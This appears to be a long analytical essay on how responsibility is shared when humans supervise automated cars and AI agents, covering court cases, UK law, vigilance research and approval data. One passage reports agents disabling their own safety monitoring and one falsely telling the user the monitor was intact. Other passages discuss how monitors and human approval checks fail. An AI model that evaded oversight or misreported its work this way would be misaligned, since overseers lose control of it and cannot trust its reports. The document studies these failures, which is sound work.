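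Owners have a better excuse than safety drivers for not foreseeing that the system will need help. A safety driver knows that the system is unproven, but an owner has bought a product, perhaps one whose name suggests that it needs no help. Tesla has renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, describes as part of an effort to win approval there. A customer who buys the system under its new name has less reason to be surprised when it needs help. On the control view, a company that misleads its customers about what a system can do takes on some of the responsibility for their mistakes.

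### Two drivers in court

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Tesla's owner, Kevin Aziz Riad, was at the wheel. He worked for a limousine service, but his girlfriend was with him and he seems to have been on a private trip. According to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*, the case was probably the first US felony prosecution of a driver using such a system.

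His case and that of Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, make a natural comparison:

| | Vasquez | Aziz Riad |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Paid safety driver on shift | Owner |
| Automation | Prototype designed for Level 4 | Level 2 product on general sale |
| Task | Watch constantly and take over | Watch constantly and take over |
| Conduct | Looked down while her phone streamed a television show | Did not brake |
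| Speed at impact | 39 mph | 74 mph |
| Deaths | One | Two |
| Prison term possible before the plea | Four to eight years | More than seven years |
| Plea | Guilty to endangerment | No contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence |
| Sentence | Three years' supervised probation | Two years' probation |

Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. Along with probation, he received 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a programme at a hospital and morgue, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. He could have gone to prison for four years if he had broken the terms, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash*. A judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. The Star's *As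 a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reported that Alcazar Lopez's widow had hoped for a prison sentence and blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla. Prosecutors defended the plea deal.

If the courts had thought that a paid supervisor owed a much greater duty than an owner, Vasquez might have fared worse. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and Houck notes in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* that her felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. This is weak evidence, though, because the cases arose in different states and both ended in plea bargains. The second death and much higher speed in Aziz Riad's case could easily explain why his conviction was more serious.

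In both cases, according to Widen and Koopman, the prosecutors held that the human had ultimate responsibility for operating the vehicle safely, whatever the automation was doing. Under that theory, the responsibility does not depend on a contract of employment.

It assumes that both drivers had as much control as someone driving by hand, which should trouble supporters of the control view. If long stretches of watching dull almost everyone's attention, the two drivers had less control in the final seconds than the charges implied. Tracing helps the case against Vasquez, because she chose to start the television show. It is less clear that Aziz Riad made a comparable choice, since a failure to brake could come from distraction, drowsiness or too much trust in the car.

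### How a jury divided the fault

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Model S equipped with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him, and he settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. The plaintiffs also sued Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that the company turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

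In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. That left about two-thirds of the fault with McGee. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages divided between them, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

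The jury held the driver, who was looking for his phone, about twice as responsible for the crash as Tesla. The size of the award doesn't show that the jury mainly blamed Tesla, because more than four-fifths of it was punitive damages, which punish a company's conduct rather than measure its share in causing the crash.

This case fits the control view well. Nobody was paying McGee to supervise Autopilot, but he could have left the phone on the floor. Tesla controlled how the software worked and what it was called. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the name alone showed Tesla was willing to mislead.

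No jury divided the fault for the Tempe crash, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family and Vasquez pleaded guilty, so we can only guess how one would have done it. A supporter of the role view would expect a jury to assign a paid driver more than the two-thirds of the fault assigned to McGee, while a supporter of the employer view would expect less. Uber chose its drivers, set their hours and could have watched them on camera, whereas Tesla had much less control over who bought its cars.

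Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver, and it maintains that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the Chamber and its allies argue that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The court could accept both arguments without deciding that McGee was any more at fault than the jury found.

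Finding out who had control can also take some investigation. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A driver who overrides the software, even by mistake, has taken back control, so it would be misleading to say the car was driving itself.

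### A British law that follows control

British criminal law includes something close to the control view. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person in an authorised self-driving vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so, while its self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. According to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024), it would be inappropriate to hold the human responsible for how the vehicle behaves, because a vehicle is authorised only if it can drive safely and lawfully without a human watching the road.

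According to the UK Parliament website, the responsibility shifts to the "authorised self-driving entity", the organisation answerable for the vehicle's self-driving.

The user-in-charge loses the immunity in four situations, and in each of them the person could have done something about the problem:

- The vehicle asks the user to take over, and the time allowed for this runs out. The user is then responsible, unless the vehicle breaks the rules for dealing with a user who fails to respond.
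- The user gets out and leaves the vehicle parked or stopped illegally.
- The vehicle enters a toll road or charging zone and nobody pays.
- The user tampers with the equipment so that the vehicle drives itself where it has no authorisation to, or knows that somebody else has done so.

For other purposes the law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The user must hold a licence and stay fit to drive, because the vehicle may hand back control. As in tracing, someone who gives up the ability to take over by climbing into the back seat while the feature is on keeps these duties. The Act still treats that person as the driver, and it is an offence to use the vehicle with nobody in a position to control it.

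The Act also protects people who get control too late for it to help. If a car drives itself into a dangerous position and hands over just before a collision, the person who takes the wheel commits no offence as long as their driving from then on meets the standard of a careful and competent driver.

How much warning makes a handover fair is still an open question. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems requires at least 10 seconds, but the Act sets no figure. In its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government asks what the minimum should be. Widen and Koopman doubt that 10 seconds will always be enough, because the car might already have put the driver in a position the driver cannot recover from. Houck quotes Jim McBride, Ford's expert on driverless vehicles, as saying that asking drivers to intervene instantly was "not a fair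 proposition".

American drivers have less certainty. Widen and Koopman warned in 2023 that a manufacturer's description of a car as Level 3 would not bind a criminal court. An owner who read a book while the car drove, as the manufacturer allowed, might still face charges for what the car did.

The British definition does not depend on pay. Under the Act, an employee in a company van with an authorised feature switched on has the same immunity as a private owner. Neither a paid safety driver in an unauthorised prototype nor the unpaid owner of a car with Level 2 driver-assistance software has immunity, because under the *Explanatory Notes* a human driver remains responsible for any vehicle without authorised self-driving technology.

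The sections on the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act passed, and the government aims to have the full regulations in place from the second half of 2027. To get the immunity, a person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which could be difficult without data from the vehicle's manufacturer.

The call for evidence also covers journeys with no user-in-charge, which a licensed company will oversee. Some of that company's staff will be remote assistants, who help the software by identifying objects or suggesting a path. The government says their tasks should not be safety critical and that the software should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Yet it asks what training, health checks, vetting and limits on working hours these assistants should have. Vetting them would be odd if duties depended only on control, so the questions suggest that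 a job can bring duties even when it gives little control. However, the government is only asking, and limits on hours may be meant to protect the workers.

### People who instruct AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, such as rewriting software or sorting someone's email. Many agents pause before a risky step so that a person can approve or refuse it. This gives the person control over the step, but they may have no basis for deciding, for example if they cannot read the command and so cannot foresee what it will do.

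On the control view, a user's duty when approving an action depends on what they can understand and how much damage the action could do. A programmer who approves the deletion of a company's customer records without reading the request is careless. A shopkeeper who approves an obscure command because the agent described it as routine maintenance has a much better excuse. The developer has less excuse than the shopkeeper because it could have made the agent describe the command more clearly.

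Sometimes a person gains control only after the AI has acted. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for people building products on its models, describes a monitor that can stop an agent's work. The monitor does not check each action beforehand, so it may detect a problem only after the action is complete, when stopping the agent will not undo it. OpenAI advises showing the error to "the user or operator responsible for the task", who should compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes. This advice is the same whether or not that person is paid. It would be unfair to blame them for failing to prevent the action, but they may well be the best person to repair it.

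In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Each agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told the user that it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

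The staff who gave these instructions are hard to classify. OpenAI called one of them "the user", and they were using the agents for ordinary engineering work. But they worked for OpenAI, which was still investigating the reliability of the systems they were directing. They were paid, but not to test the agents. Without their job descriptions, the role view gives no clear answer.

The control view does not need the classification. Few people would expect a routine instruction about a different matter to affect a security system, so giving it was not careless. Now that OpenAI has published the incidents, staff who know that agents can misread instructions in this way have good reason to check for changes to monitoring before they accept an agent's work. A false answer from the agent partly excuses them, but anyone approving changes to safety software should probably inspect the changes directly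 rather than rely on the agent's account.

The people who built the monitoring had more control than the staff giving instructions, because they could make the monitoring hard for an agent to switch off during a routine task. OpenAI says it is working on this. That part of the duty belongs to the developer, no matter how carefully its staff word their requests.

### What pay buys

Critics of the control view can point out that paid supervisors usually have more control than users. A developer pays for a supervisor's time and normally provides training and some authority to intervene. Vasquez had three weeks of instruction, which is more than a Tesla owner gets from a manual. If time, training and authority are all forms of control, then the control view also implies that paid supervisors generally owe more than users, and it begins to look like the role view with a different explanation.

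The two views differ over how much effort a person must make to foresee a danger. Suppose the notes for a software update warn that the car now brakes late for cyclists at dusk. A safety driver and an owner both skip the notes, and that evening each hits a cyclist. Neither foresaw the danger, so if only actual foresight counted, both would have an excuse, and supervisors could reduce their duties by learning as little as possible.

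On the control view, then, duty must depend partly on what people would have known if they had made a reasonable effort. It is reasonable to expect someone to spend an hour reading technical notes when that hour is part of their working day, but not when they are a parent about to drive to school. Reasonable effort therefore depends on the job, and defenders of the control view have to concede a good deal to the role view.

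Defenders might reply that free time matters here, rather than pay, since a retired engineer could read the notes as easily as a safety driver. But few people would blame the engineer for spending the hour in the garden and reading only the short warning on the car's screen. The safety driver is less free to do that because she agreed to prepare for the drive, and the company put the car on the road assuming she would.

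A second example separates control from the task a person has accepted. A test car has one stop button in the front and another in the back. The safety driver on duty sits in front, and an off-duty colleague with the same training is getting a lift home in the back. Both are reading when the car fails to detect a pedestrian. Either could have stopped it, but the driver on duty is much more at fault. Her colleague would have had to press the button if he had happened to look up and see the pedestrian, but he had no duty to keep watch. This difference would remain if both were volunteers, so it comes from neither pay nor control.

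A person's duty seems to extend no further than their control, since nobody can owe an intervention they were unable to make. Anyone who notices a danger and can easily stop it should do so. But the duty to keep watch for danger depends on something else, such as having agreed to watch or having created the risk. A Tesla owner creates a risk by switching on the driving software, and so has to keep watch even though it isn't their job.

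If less control means less duty, companies might also be tempted to protect people from blame by giving them less to do. Under the control view, moving a monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat reduces the monitor's duty, but whoever made that decision is responsible for its effects. The control view therefore leads to the same conclusions as the employer view in many cases, because employers make most of the decisions that determine how much their staff can control.

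An employer can also reduce a driver's control without changing the car. A safety driver whose company discourages takeovers, as some in China do, has the same controls as a private owner but is less free to use them.

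## Can a paid supervisor stay attentive?

A duty of constant attention is fair only if people can meet it. How much blame a supervisor deserves for a lapse therefore depends partly on how well a rested, willing person can watch a dependable system for hours at a time.

Psychologists have studied how well people stay attentive during long periods of monitoring since the Second World War, and their results are discouraging for any rule that relies on willpower. But attention varies a good deal with working conditions, most of which the employer sets.

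### Fatigue, declining vigilance and complacency

Three different problems can make a supervisor miss a failure, and they are easy to confuse:

| Problem | Cause | When it begins | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Too little sleep, long hours or night work | Over a shift, or over several days | Sleep and time off |
| Declining vigilance | Watching continuously for something that seldom happens | Within about half an hour, even in rested people | A short break or an interruption |
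| Automation complacency | Using automation that behaves consistently while other tasks compete for attention | After about 20 minutes in one well-known experiment | Fewer competing tasks, or automation whose reliability visibly varies |

Tired drivers usually know they are tired and can tell a manager, so it is fairly reasonable to make them personally responsible for reporting fatigue. Declining vigilance affects even well-rested people, and an employer can predict it without knowing anything about the individual. Complacency may be the hardest of the three to notice in oneself, because it probably feels like reasonable trust in a machine that works. It can also occur without fatigue, which the NTSB ruled out in the Tempe crash.

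### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They missed more blips as the watch went on, although they were well trained and clearly motivated, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Academies' book *Workload Transition*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

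Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock. Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* describes a hand that moved in regular steps but jumped two steps at once about 12 times in each half hour. Watchers had to press a button whenever they saw a double jump, and usually did nothing else for two hours. In the results he published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other tasks. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

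Watchers also miss many signals before their performance starts to decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, people first detected about 85% of the signals and ended at about 75%. In the other two, they started at around 70% and ended slightly above 50%. These signals appeared about 30 times an hour, whereas a safety driver in a mature test car may go days without seeing a serious failure.

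Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The last result is a problem for the simplest form of the role view, because a contract clause and a poster in a drivers' lounge are both ways of urging people to be attentive.

### What declines during a watch

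A watcher may detect fewer signals because they have become harder to tell from the background, or because the watcher now wants more evidence before pressing the button. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell signals from the background, called "sensitivity" (d′), from the amount of evidence a person wants before responding, called the "criterion".

Sensitivity is calculated from the share of real signals a person reports (hits) and the share of harmless events they wrongly report (false alarms):

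d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Two imaginary watchers, Anna and Ben, both start with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, so each has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later, Anna has 69% hits and 7% false alarms. Her d′ is still 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, so she can tell signals from background as well as before but has become more cautious. Ben also has 69% hits, but still has 16% false alarms. His d′ has fallen to 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, so he has become worse at telling signals from background.

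In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that they became less sensitive. Researchers have disagreed since then about which usually happens. *The vigilance decrement* reports that recent work has challenged the role of sensitivity, and raises the possibility that people simply stop attending for parts of a long watch.

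What an employer should do depends on whether a driver is hesitating or has stopped paying attention. A cautious driver hesitates because most oddities so far have been harmless, and companies that discourage unnecessary takeovers, as some in China do, make the hesitation worse. An employer could instead tell drivers that it prefers ten needless takeovers to one late one. That message would help much less if a driver's mind has wandered, because that driver needs a break.

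Supervising a car is also less monotonous than watching a clock. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals at once, sometimes for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout. A busy street may therefore prevent a driver's performance from declining over time, but the driver may still be unreliable.

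### Monitoring automation that seldom changes

The clock test involved no automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

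For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, whether high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. They seem to have stopped checking because the routine was consistent, even when it was consistently poor and they had plenty of reason to check.

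When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency may therefore be partly a way of coping with too much work, by paying less attention to whatever seems to be working without supervision.

This supports the industry guidance that a safety driver's sole responsibility should be safety. It also suggests that Uber made complacency more likely by giving a lone driver the record-keeping as well. A private owner with children arguing in the back seat has competing tasks too, though no employer assigned them. Giving someone a single task doesn't fully solve the problem, since Mackworth's watchers had only one and their performance still declined. The flight simulator sessions lasted only half an hour, much less than a working day.

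In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking for oneself. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it, or to follow wrong advice. It affects teams as well as individuals, and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

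Automation bias is probably a greater danger for Utah's reviewing doctors than for safety drivers, because each doctor sees the system's recommendation before judging it. The doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. That figure alone does not show whether they checked carefully or deferred to the system, since the system may usually have been right.

### Drivers who looked and still crashed

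Most rules for test drivers treat attention as something visible, such as keeping eyes on the road and hands near the wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that a driver can do both and still fail to act. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect automated car. After half an hour, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to intervene.

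Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and Victor and colleagues had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the danger but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

A driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between seeing a hazard and responding to it. Drivers supervising the automation began to brake or steer significantly later than those driving manually, which left them less time before a collision. It found no reliable difference in how soon the two groups first looked at a hazard.

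The 21 drivers do not seem careless, because they had done what the reminders asked. Victor and colleagues recommended that carmakers either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists. Their advice is somewhat more credible because they all worked for Volvo Cars and it placed a burden on their own industry.

A professional safety driver chosen for expecting the software to fail might do better. But telling someone about a car's limits is clearly not enough to make them expect failure. Experiencing failures may do more, which is one reason companies stage them in training.

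If 28% of ordinary drivers in the experiment could miss an obstacle directly in front of them after half an hour, a court that treats every such crash as gross inattention is probably asking too much of owners. A safety driver who crashed in the same way would have a similar excuse, unless the job had given them a better understanding of when to step in. Either excuse would be much weaker if the driver had been holding a phone.

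### How better software can weaken supervision

Developers expect their systems to improve during testing. Safety should improve too, but it may improve much less than the software does. The figures below are invented to show why.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between software failures | 100 | 10,000 |
| Failures the supervisor misses | 1% | 30% |
| Miles between unhandled failures | 10,000 | About 33,000 |
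| Driving time between failures at 25 mph | 4 hours | 400 hours |

The average distance between unhandled failures is the number of miles between failures divided by the share of failures the supervisor misses. For the early version, that is 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 miles. For the later one, it is 10,000 ÷ 0.3, or about 33,000 miles. The software has become a hundred times more reliable, but the car and driver together are only about three times safer. If the driver still missed only 1% of failures, an unhandled failure would happen once in a million miles.

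The driver of the early version deals with a failure roughly twice a shift. The driver of the later version, at 40 hours of driving a week, goes ten weeks between failures. The two are unlikely to be equally ready, although the rise from 1% to 30% is only an assumption. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives some support for a rise, since people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent. The flight simulator experiment gives weaker support, because it compared constant with varying reliability rather than good automation with bad.

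Even on these pessimistic figures, the better software does not make each mile more dangerous. If the driver missed every failure of the later version, there would be one unhandled failure per 10,000 miles, the same rate as before. The total number of accidents could still rise if the company responds by testing more. It should expect 10 unhandled failures a month if it drives 100,000 miles a month with the early version, and 30 if it drives a million with the later one.

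To a driver in one car, ten quiet weeks look like evidence that the software is nearly finished, and the driver has no way of measuring how much their own readiness has slipped. The company's records can show whether drivers' reactions are getting slower. Under the control view, the company should check those records and change the job before the software gets so good that its supervisors stop being useful.

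### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Supervision is easier to measure with software agents than with cars, because each approval is recorded. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, originally asked the user by default to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users could also let it proceed without asking and interrupt it when they saw something wrong.

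In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often people let an AI agent approve its own actions and how often they interrupted it. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

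Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users check each step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. That may well be sensible, but the software no longer stops and waits for their decision, so they have to notice trouble themselves. The figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also includes Anthropic's caution that some people may have changed the default settings because they preferred greater independence.

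People also supervised complex work less closely. Among programmers who built their own tools on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The complex tasks included writing a compiler and searching for unknown security flaws, where a mistake could be much more serious.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of requests for permission. This does not prove that they read the requests carelessly, because most requests are probably harmless. If 99% of them were safe, a user who approved 97% would be stricter than necessary. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they clearly read some of what they are shown, but a plan gives a programmer much more to disagree with than a single command does.

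Anthropic's better evidence comes from a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. With a sample this large, chance would typically shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way.

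Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. The gap could reflect declining vigilance, but those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The testers also had less at stake than real users, since the code was not theirs. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic used the results to promote an automated check that replaces most of these requests, which gave it an interest in showing that people do badly. The 13.6% figure is still not reassuring, but a programmer protecting her own company's database might do considerably better.

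Paying the testers did not make them vigilant, but nobody had hired them to look for dangerous commands, and they had no reason to think that anyone was relying on them to find one. The study is therefore a fair test of whether pay alone makes people attentive, but not of whether people are attentive after agreeing to supervise.

Many users have also reduced the number of requests they see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off or told the software to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. An employer could forbid its supervisors from doing this, but they would then see more requests and might read each one less carefully.

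### Shift limits and breaks

Shift limits mainly address fatigue. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium acknowledged in 2019 that no definitive body of research existed on limits for test drivers, so it pointed companies towards the rules for pilots, bus drivers and railway staff. Those rules are a reasonable starting point, but most of those workers operate a vehicle or an aircraft themselves for at least part of their shift, so they may stay engaged in ways that a safety driver does not.

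The consortium's baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours comes too late to prevent the decline in vigilance, which is usually complete after about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A truck on a highway cannot stop every five minutes, but a company could schedule shorter stints or have two trained people take turns. In China, Chu and colleagues' drivers usually worked stints of under an hour, which fit the evidence better than two-hour stints.

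### Second operators

The consortium recommends having a second person in early testing, with the work clearly divided between the two and either of them free to raise a concern.

Adding a second supervisor helps a lot if the two people's lapses are unrelated. If each misses 30% of failures, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But two people in the same car share the same view and the same monotony, and each may assume that the other is watching. If the second person misses two-thirds of the failures that the first one misses, the pair will miss 20%. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias also affects teams, so unrelated lapses are unlikely.

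The timing of the recommendation is also questionable. Early software fails often and unpredictably, so a second person is useful then, but the frequent failures also help keep the driver alert. As failures become rare, a driver working alone is more likely to lose attention. A company that removes the second person because testing is going well may do so just as the driver begins to need help.

### Gaze monitoring

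Cameras that track a driver's eyes work well against obvious distraction. The consortium prefers systems that give immediate warnings. If a system doesn't, it wants companies to review the recordings regularly. It expects monitoring to become more important as the software matures, which fits the worked example.

The test-track experiments only partly support this, since drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. A company can use camera footage to prove that a driver was looking away, but not that a driver who was looking ahead was ready to act.

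Cars on general sale also monitor their owners, sometimes less accurately. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study, one owner recalled forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and prompted them to take over. Another found it hard to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. A required movement can show that a driver is present, but it is weak evidence that they are following the traffic.

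### Planted failures

Employers can also keep supervisors alert by planting failures for them to find. Airport security services do something similar, using software to add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Laboratory research supports the method well. People notice more when signals are frequent, and in several experiments in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, those who began with frequent signals continued to do better even after signals became rare. Planted failures also let an employer give the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's watchers, which real failures are too rare to allow.

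Planting test cases is easy and safe wherever a supervisor reviews something on a screen. Anthropic only had to change the text of a request. Doctronic could add an invented patient with a dangerous combination of medicines to its reviewers' cases, as long as no pharmacy could receive the prescription. An evaluator's manager could insert a faulty result among the samples and see whether anyone reports it.

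Deliberately introducing a fault on a public road could kill someone. The consortium says companies should never do it, and recommends closed courses or simulators instead. A driver tested on a closed course knows that a fault is likely, so success there may not carry over to ordinary traffic. Safety drivers could instead respond to harmless signals during a real trip, such as a symbol on the dashboard, though this would add a second task and might draw their eyes away from the road.

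Planted failures have better experimental support than gaze monitoring for keeping people mentally engaged, but they are hardest to use in test cars, where a lapse is most immediately dangerous. The best available combination there is probably short stints, a second person who takes turns at the wheel, and cameras that detect phone use and drowsiness. The employer has to provide nearly all of this, and the driver can fairly be expected to use what is provided. An ordinary owner on a long drive has only what the carmaker built in.

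### Comparing paid and unpaid supervisors

To find out whether paid supervisors really watch more carefully than users, researchers would have to measure both on the same system. Comparing today's safety drivers with today's car owners would not be enough, because companies select and train their drivers. A better study would recruit one pool of people and assign them at random to four groups:

| | Paid by the hour | Unpaid |
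|---|---|---|
| Asked to supervise, and told that others rely on them to catch failures | Group A | Group B |
| Asked only to use the system for a task of their own | Group C | Group D |

All four groups would use the same software for the same length of time, with the same breaks and the same instructions about the software's limits. After several weeks without a failure, each person would face one planted failure. Drivers would face it in a simulator, and people using an agent would face it in a harmless copy of the software. The researchers would record whether each person noticed the failure, how long they took to respond and, for drivers, where they were looking.

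The study would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed failures from 30% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing that many people would be expensive in a driving simulator but realistic for software, given that Anthropic tested 1,053 people.

If the paid groups did better whether or not they had agreed to supervise, pay itself would matter. If groups A and B did equally well and both beat the others, the difference would come from accepting the task, and a volunteer could fairly owe as much attention as an employee. If all four groups missed about the same number of failures, it would be unfair to hold paid supervisors to a stricter standard of attention just because they took the job.

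A fifth group could receive the same pay and instructions as group A, but also work shorter stints, have a partner and be tested with regular planted failures. If only that group did clearly better, the employer's arrangements would be protecting the public, and a company that didn't provide them could hardly blame its supervisors for missing failures that most people would miss.

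## Does training separate testers from users?

Safety drivers normally take a course before they supervise a car in traffic, but most car owners do not. The role view relies on this difference. It is fair to expect more of safety drivers if the course makes them better than owners at noticing failures and acting on them, but there is much less reason to do so if it only teaches them facts for an exam.

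### What test drivers learn

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends a course that begins without any automation:

| Stage | What the driver does | How the stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Studies traffic law, practises braking, swerving and defensive driving on a closed course, then drives on the kinds of road where the tests will take place | Written exam and a driving test with an experienced instructor |
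| Classroom | Learns what each sensor does well and badly, how to tell whether the software is driving, and where it is likely to fail | Leads directly into the closed course |
| Closed course | Supervises the car while actors perform scripted actions, then takes over when trainers introduce faults | Written test and practical assessment, which the driver must pass before going onto public roads |
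| Supervised road work | Rides along or assists another driver, then supervises the car in increasingly difficult traffic | Experienced staff confirm the driver's skills |
| Re-evaluation | Answers questions on the current hardware and software, and practises skills that road tests seldom require | Continues throughout the job, with retraining after an infraction or a long absence |

The closed course also includes frequent, random tests of the driver's responses. These are meant to teach drivers to notice when their attention is drifting, a skill few people could learn from a manual.

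Each company adapts the course to its own vehicles and decides who has passed, so two qualified drivers from different companies may differ considerably in ability. The best practice also does not cover people who test Level 2 software, though their work is closest to what owners do.

### What buyers receive

Most buyers of partly automated cars neither seek nor receive formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error, according to Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*.

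Practice of this kind can make people less attentive supervisors. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) found that drivers with experience of these systems were almost twice as likely to do something distracting with the automation on as when driving manually. Less experienced drivers did not show this pattern, though they tended to be somewhat drowsy.

Buyers might well accept more training if carmakers offered it. Greatbatch and colleagues asked people to drive a Ford along a 107-mile route and gave half of them access to short interactive lessons on the way. Nobody told these drivers to use the lessons, but more than 80% of them completed most or all of the lessons. The researchers did not examine whether the lessons improved driving. They also chose a quiet route and safe places for each lesson to start, which a carmaker could not easily do for every customer.

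### Practising with failures

The best evidence for staging faults on a closed course comes from a study that used a simulated spacecraft. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise the spacecraft's life-support system with a computer aid that sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten faults for half the students, and caught every fault for the other half.

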